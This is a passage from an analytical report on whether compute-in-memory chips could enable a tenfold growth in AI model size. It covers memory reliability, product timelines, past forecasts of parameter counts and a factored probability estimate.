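In a stacked chip, a fault in one die can also waste the die bonded to it. If 90% of the processor dies and 90% of the memory dies were good, and the manufacturer bonded them without testing, only 81% of the pairs would work. Testing before bonding avoids much of this waste, but bonding itself can introduce faults.

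To deal with these problems, Raptor keeps 72 of the 840 memory banks on each chiplet as spares that can replace faulty ones. It also stores extra check bytes with each 128 bytes of data so that the chip can correct errors. The DRAM must work at up to 105 °C because it is close to the processor. At that temperature, its cells hold their charge for only 4 milliseconds instead of the usual 32, so the chip must refresh them eight times as often. d-Matrix made the banks unusually small so that refreshing uses only 1.37% of the bandwidth.

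Reliability becomes harder to maintain as the number of chips rises. If an operator stored a trillion-parameter model on 33,000 Vanguard dies and one die in a thousand failed each year, each copy of the model would lose about 33 dies a year. Each die holds different weights, so the system would need spare dies and a way to write the lost weights to them quickly.

### From first silicon to volume

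After tape-out, the factory makes the first wafers, and engineers test the chips and correct any mistakes, sometimes with another tape-out. Customers then evaluate samples before ordering in volume. The companies' announcements show roughly how long this takes.

| Project | Earlier step | Later step | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung's processing in DRAM | Proof of concept, 2021 | LPDDR5X-PIM product, 2026 | About 5 years |
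| d-Matrix's first generation | First chip shipped, November 2024 | Corsair in full production, June 2026 | 19 months |
| EnCharge EN100 | Announced, May 2025 | No shipment date by November 2026 | More than 17 months so far |
| Honda and Mythic's car chip | Agreement, February 2026 | Prototypes in vehicles, late 2020s or early 2030s | Several years |

Mythic's second generation has taken longer than planned. In 2023, Mythic expected the M2000 series to near production in 2024. It now promises Vanguard, which it also calls the M2, for 2027. The delay is partly financial, because the company had to recover from its cash crisis. Mythic says it has since rebuilt its architecture as well.

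The difference in companies' resources helps explain the pace. d-Matrix's $450 million round was large for a start-up, but Nvidia took in nearly $20 billion in one quarter from its first production shipments of Rubin racks. A company of Nvidia's size can pay for several designs at once and survive a bad one, while a smaller company can easily run out of money because of one slow product, as Mythic's experience shows.

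A developer planning a 28-trillion-parameter model for 2027 would have to order hardware already in production or very close to it. Corsair is available, and Raptor and Vanguard may arrive in 2027. TetraMem's MLX300 has only just reached tape-out. The next analog generation would also need far more capacity. Even if TetraMem's next chip held a hundred times as many weights as the MLX300, the model would need about 4,400 of those chips.

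## What forecasts have said, and how to make one

Most public forecasts of model size were too high, and the best-known success probably depends on counting a model that nobody had fully trained. Anyone forecasting the effect of compute-in-memory will also have to decide which models count.

### A hundred trillion parameters

In February 2020, three months before OpenAI published GPT-3, Barnett (2020) asked users of Metaculus, *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* Metaculus is a website that combines many people's probabilities into a community forecast. About 200 people took part, and the community forecast reached 90%. Metaculus resolved the question as Yes in March 2022, almost four years before the deadline.

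The evidence was probably BaGuaLu, a Chinese training system. Its designers claimed that spring that it could handle 174 trillion parameters, and press coverage treated this as already achieved. The Star's *China supercomputer achieves global first with ‘brain-scale’ AI model* (2022) reports that the machine had "successfully run" a model as sophisticated as a human brain. But nobody had trained a useful model of that size, so forecasters who expected the question to require one could reasonably give it a low probability.

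In January 2023, Metaculus' *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters* (2023) set a stricter test with the same deadline, excluding mixture-of-experts models such as BaGuaLu's. The community forecast was 28% at one point in 2025 and 15% late in the year, with only 35 people taking part. No developer is known to have trained such a model, so the question should have resolved No.

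Even 15% was too high for a properly trained model. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model with 100 trillion parameters needs 2,000 trillion tokens, ten times the unique text that Nesov assumes developers can find. Training it would take 6 × 10¹⁴ × 2 × 10¹⁵ = 1.2 × 10³⁰ operations, more than five times his estimate for a leading company's run in 2031. A team could have met the deadline only by training a demonstration model on very little text.

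A third question, Metaculus' *How many billions of parameters will the largest machine learning model trained* (2020), is about the largest model trained before 2030. The median forecast was 2.08 quadrillion parameters in December 2024 and fell to 1.01 quadrillion by November 2025. The community then gave only a 25% chance that the answer would be below 190 trillion, nearly seven times the 28-trillion-parameter target used here.

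These forecasts look extreme next to Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, since reaching a quadrillion by the end of 2029 would take more than fivefold growth every year. But if BaGuaLu's 174 trillion counts as the existing record, the median forecast implies less than a sixfold increase in nearly eight years. The forecasters may have had that record in mind, since their lower estimate was only slightly above it.

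### The rumour about GPT-4

In August 2021, the American chipmaker Cerebras announced that a cluster of 192 of its CS-2 computers could support models with 120 trillion parameters. VentureBeat's *Cerebras CS-2 brain-scale chip can power AI models with 120 trillion parameters* (2021) quotes Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, as saying that the industry was moving past trillion-parameter models and that the company was extending that boundary a hundredfold.

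Cerebras had tested the system with "synthetic parameters", meaning placeholder numbers, and had not trained a model. The weights would have been stored outside the processors, in a separate memory unit called MemoryX. Will Knight reported this in Wired, in *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*, and quoted Feldman's prediction about OpenAI's next model: "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters."

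Feldman added that GPT-4 would not be ready for several years. It came out 19 months later, probably with about 1.8 trillion parameters, so his figure was about 55 times too high. He may have been thinking of a later model, but he also had a commercial reason to expect enormous models, because Cerebras was selling hardware to train them.

People dropped the prediction's qualifications as they repeated it. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*, a writer apologises for having turned Feldman's remark into a headline in September 2021. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied the figure soon afterwards, and the writer published a correction in April 2022. The most popular versions appeared later, after the release of ChatGPT, when two images comparing the sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-4 drew about 5 million views. Altman called the figure "complete bullshit", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO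 dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*.

This episode shows that a chipmaker's claim about the largest model its hardware supports is weak evidence that a developer will train a model that large. It also shows that a single remark repeated by thousands of people is still one piece of evidence, which applies to today's rumours about closed models with 10 trillion parameters.

### What should count as a model

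The play-money betting site Manifold ran a market titled *An AI model with 100 trillion parameters exists*, with a deadline at the end of 2025. In the comments, traders found ways to satisfy the wording without building anything useful. One proposed merging 1,400 copies of Llama 2 into a mixture of experts and training the result briefly. With the 70-billion-parameter version, that would give 98 trillion parameters. Another argued that a model exists as soon as a computer has filled in its starting values, before any training.

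A list of markets on Manifold put the probability at 6% in December 2025. Metaculus had resolved a similar question as Yes more than three years earlier. The two sites largely agreed on the facts. One Manifold trader cited M6-10T, with 10 trillion parameters, as the public record for model size, and others pointed out that nobody had a business reason to train a model ten times larger.

A later market on open-weight models, Manifold's *Weights in largest open-weight AI model before July 2026?* (2025), dealt with the problem by excluding "exceedingly large but useless models". In November 2025, it gave a 54% chance of a model with at least 2.5 trillion parameters and a 21% chance of one with at least 5 trillion. The largest known open-weight models at the deadline had 1.6 trillion. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, arrived in July, so the central forecast was roughly right about size but slightly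 early. Only three people seem to have traded, so its accuracy may have been luck.

Secrecy also makes forecasts of model size hard to settle. OpenAI stopped publishing parameter counts with GPT-4, as The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO sees end of an era in number of parameters* recounts, and Altman said developers should focus on what models can do. Manifold's market *Will GPT-5 have over 1 trillion parameters?* was still open in May 2026, although OpenAI had released GPT-5 the previous August. Traders put the probability at 93% but had no official figure to settle the question.

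The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* has a clearer procedure. It covers models trained with at least 10²⁷ operations and specifies in advance that Epoch AI's estimate will be used if the developer gives no figure. The same rule would work less well for parameter counts. Even Epoch AI's "confident" estimates can be wrong by a factor of three, so a model estimated at 28 trillion parameters could easily have 10 trillion or 80 trillion.

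A published parameter count or downloadable weights would be the best proof that a model has reached the target. Forecasters who also accept outside estimates should expect disputes over any figure below about 84 trillion parameters, three times the target. The requirement that people use the model excludes merged copies, untrained weights and short demonstrations.

### What hardware forecasters expected

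Some hardware optimists in 2021 expected a new memory technology to make much larger models possible. DRAM prices had fallen only slowly since about 2010, but researchers were working on so many alternatives that one seemed likely to succeed.

One candidate was NRAM, which stores a bit by pushing carbon nanotubes together or apart. Its developer, the American company Nantero, claimed that each layer would hold 640 megabits per square millimetre. At that density, eight layers on top of Cerebras's 46,225-square-millimetre processor would hold about 30 terabytes, twice the space needed for the weights of the 28-trillion-parameter target at 4 bits each.

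None of the data-centre systems described in earlier sections uses NRAM. Memory for large models still grew quickly, because manufacturers gave each processor more HBM and linked more processors together. The optimists were right that hardware would support larger models, but it did so through improvements to an existing technology. Predicting that engineers will find some way to add memory is much easier than predicting which new device they will use.

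A more recent forecast puts compute-in-memory later than conventional alternatives. In *AI+HW 2035*, a ten-year plan for AI and hardware, Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) expect closer integration of HBM, 3D packaging, and memory systems that combine DRAM with flash within two to five years, or by about 2031. They expect "broader adoption of compute-in-memory and analog computing" in six to ten years, between 2032 and 2036.

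Their reasons match the experimental evidence. They describe noise, drift and uneven response as "largely unresolved barriers" to large arrays of many new memory cells. They say compute-in-memory offers the best energy efficiency and computing density available today, but that scaling it to larger models "remains a significant challenge".

The group includes people from IBM, EnCharge and SEMRON, which all work on computing in memory, and from Nvidia, Google and OpenAI. People developing a technology are more likely to predict its arrival too early than too late, which makes the forecast more credible. But the forecast is rather vague, because "broader adoption" could mean use in cameras and robots instead of data centres, and a first large installation could come years before the technology is common.

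Chen and colleagues do not expect compute-in-memory to be used mainly for larger models. They want training and inference to become 1,000 times as efficient in ten years, which means doubling efficiency every year. But they think the gains from making models larger are nearing their limit. They expect small, specialised models to do most of the work in robots and other physical machines, with large models still needed for complex reasoning. If they are right, developers may use much of the efficiency gain to run more models instead of bigger ones.

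### How long new memory takes

The history of other memory technologies provides a rough check on these dates.

| Technology | Early step | First volume production or sale | Time between them | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D NAND flash | Toshiba described its design in 2007 | Samsung began mass production in 2013 | 6 years | It became the standard memory in solid-state drives |
| High-bandwidth memory | AMD and SK hynix began work around 2008 | AMD sold a graphics card with it in 2015 | About 7 years | It became the standard memory in AI processors |
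| 3D XPoint, sold as Optane | Intel and Micron announced it in 2015 | Intel sold the first drives in 2017 | 2 years | Intel decided to end the business in 2022 |

The starting points differ. Intel and Micron had worked on 3D XPoint privately for years before announcing it. SK hynix announced its first HBM chip in 2013, only two years before the graphics card went on sale. New memory therefore seems to take about two years from product announcement to first sales, and six or seven from early development.

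IBM and Micron's flash macro was a research result in 2026, closer to Toshiba's position in 2007 than to Intel's in 2015. Another six or seven years would put volume production in 2032 or 2033, at the early end of the range that Chen and colleagues give. The macro could reach production sooner because manufacturers already make 3D flash and bond wafers together. It could also take longer, since none of the three technologies in the table required customers to adapt a neural network to noisy arithmetic.

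Optane failed even though it reached the market. It was faster than flash and cheaper per gigabyte than DRAM, but customers had to change their software to get the full benefit from some versions. Micron stopped developing the technology in 2021 because it saw too little demand to justify the investment, and Intel followed a year later. A compute-in-memory chip could likewise work as promised but sell poorly because HBM and flash are good enough.

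Three cases make a weak base rate, and they overstate the chance of success. People remember HBM and 3D NAND because they succeeded, while many other proposed memories never reached volume production.

### A forecast in three factors

"Will compute-in-memory drive the next tenfold increase?" combines several questions with very different answers, so it helps to estimate them separately:

P = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

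- A: someone trains a model with at least 28 trillion total parameters and puts it into use by the chosen date.
- B: compute-in-memory hardware holds most of the first such model's weights while serving it, or does most of the arithmetic in its training.
- C: without that hardware, the developer would not have made a model of that size by the chosen date.

The word "first" matters in B because compute-in-memory would not have driven the increase if one developer reached the target with GPUs in 2027 and another matched it with flash arrays in 2031. For this calculation, compute-in-memory generously includes processing in DRAM but excludes near-memory designs such as d-Matrix's Raptor.

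The values below are illustrations based on judgement. Nobody has measured them, and a reader who disagrees can substitute others.

| | End of 2028, low | End of 2028, high | End of 2032, low | End of 2032, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the model exists | 40% | 90% | 75% | 98% |
| B: compute-in-memory served or trained it | 1% | 5% | 2% | 15% |
| C: it would not have existed otherwise | 5% | 30% | 10% | 50% |
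| Product | 0.02% | 1.4% | 0.15% | 7% |

The range for A is wide because the past growth rate depends on which models are compared. At the pace from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3, the largest published model would reach 28 trillion parameters in the autumn of 2028. At the much slower pace from GPT-4 to Kimi K3, a tenfold increase would take about 17 years. The high values come from giving more weight to the racks now in production and to Nesov's projection of 30 trillion parameters in 2027.

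B is low for 2028 because no analog product due by then could hold such a model. The 5% is mostly for processing in DRAM. By 2032, flash arrays might be available too.

C is conditional on a developer having used compute-in-memory for the first model. A company would take that risk only if it expected a large benefit, which makes C higher than it would be for a randomly chosen project. C is still well below 100%, because most developers able to train such a model could also serve it from GPUs.

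To see which factor matters most, one can take the high values and assume that each factor in turn is certain.

| Assumption | Result for 2028 | Result for 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| High values as given | 1.4% | 7% |
| A is certain | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| B is certain | 27% | 49% |
| C is certain | 4.5% | 15% |

B has the largest effect on the result in both years. Knowing that a 28-trillion-parameter model will exist barely changes the probability, but knowing that it will run on compute-in-memory raises it about twentyfold for 2028 and sevenfold for 2032. A forecaster should therefore spend less time on how fast models will grow and more on whether any large developer is about to order this hardware.

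A later deadline helps less than one might expect. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the first qualifying model arrives by the end of 2028, with a 3% chance that it uses compute-in-memory, and a 25% chance that it arrives between 2029 and 2032, when the chance of using compute-in-memory has risen to 30%. The average over both periods is

(0.70 × 0.03 + 0.25 × 0.30) ÷ 0.95 ≈ 10%

The hardware becomes ten times as likely to be used, but the first model has probably already appeared by then. A larger target gives the technology more time. For a model with 100 trillion parameters by 2032, optimistic values might be 90% for A, 25% for B and 50% for C, which gives 11%, slightly higher than the 7% for the smaller target.

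Changing the definition of B mostly moves the uncertainty to the other estimates. If B required only that a compute-in-memory chip do any part of the work for any customer, it might be 60% by 2032. But a chip that handles a small part of the service is rarely the reason a model exists, so C might fall to 5%. With A at 98%, the product would be about 3%, less than half the result under the stricter definition.

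The forecast could also be settled long before 2032. If a developer releases a 28-trillion-parameter model and serves it from ordinary GPUs or TPUs, B becomes zero for that target, however well compute-in-memory performs afterwards. The opposite result would take longer to confirm, because a developer would have to disclose the model's size and hardware and explain why it could not have built the model another way.
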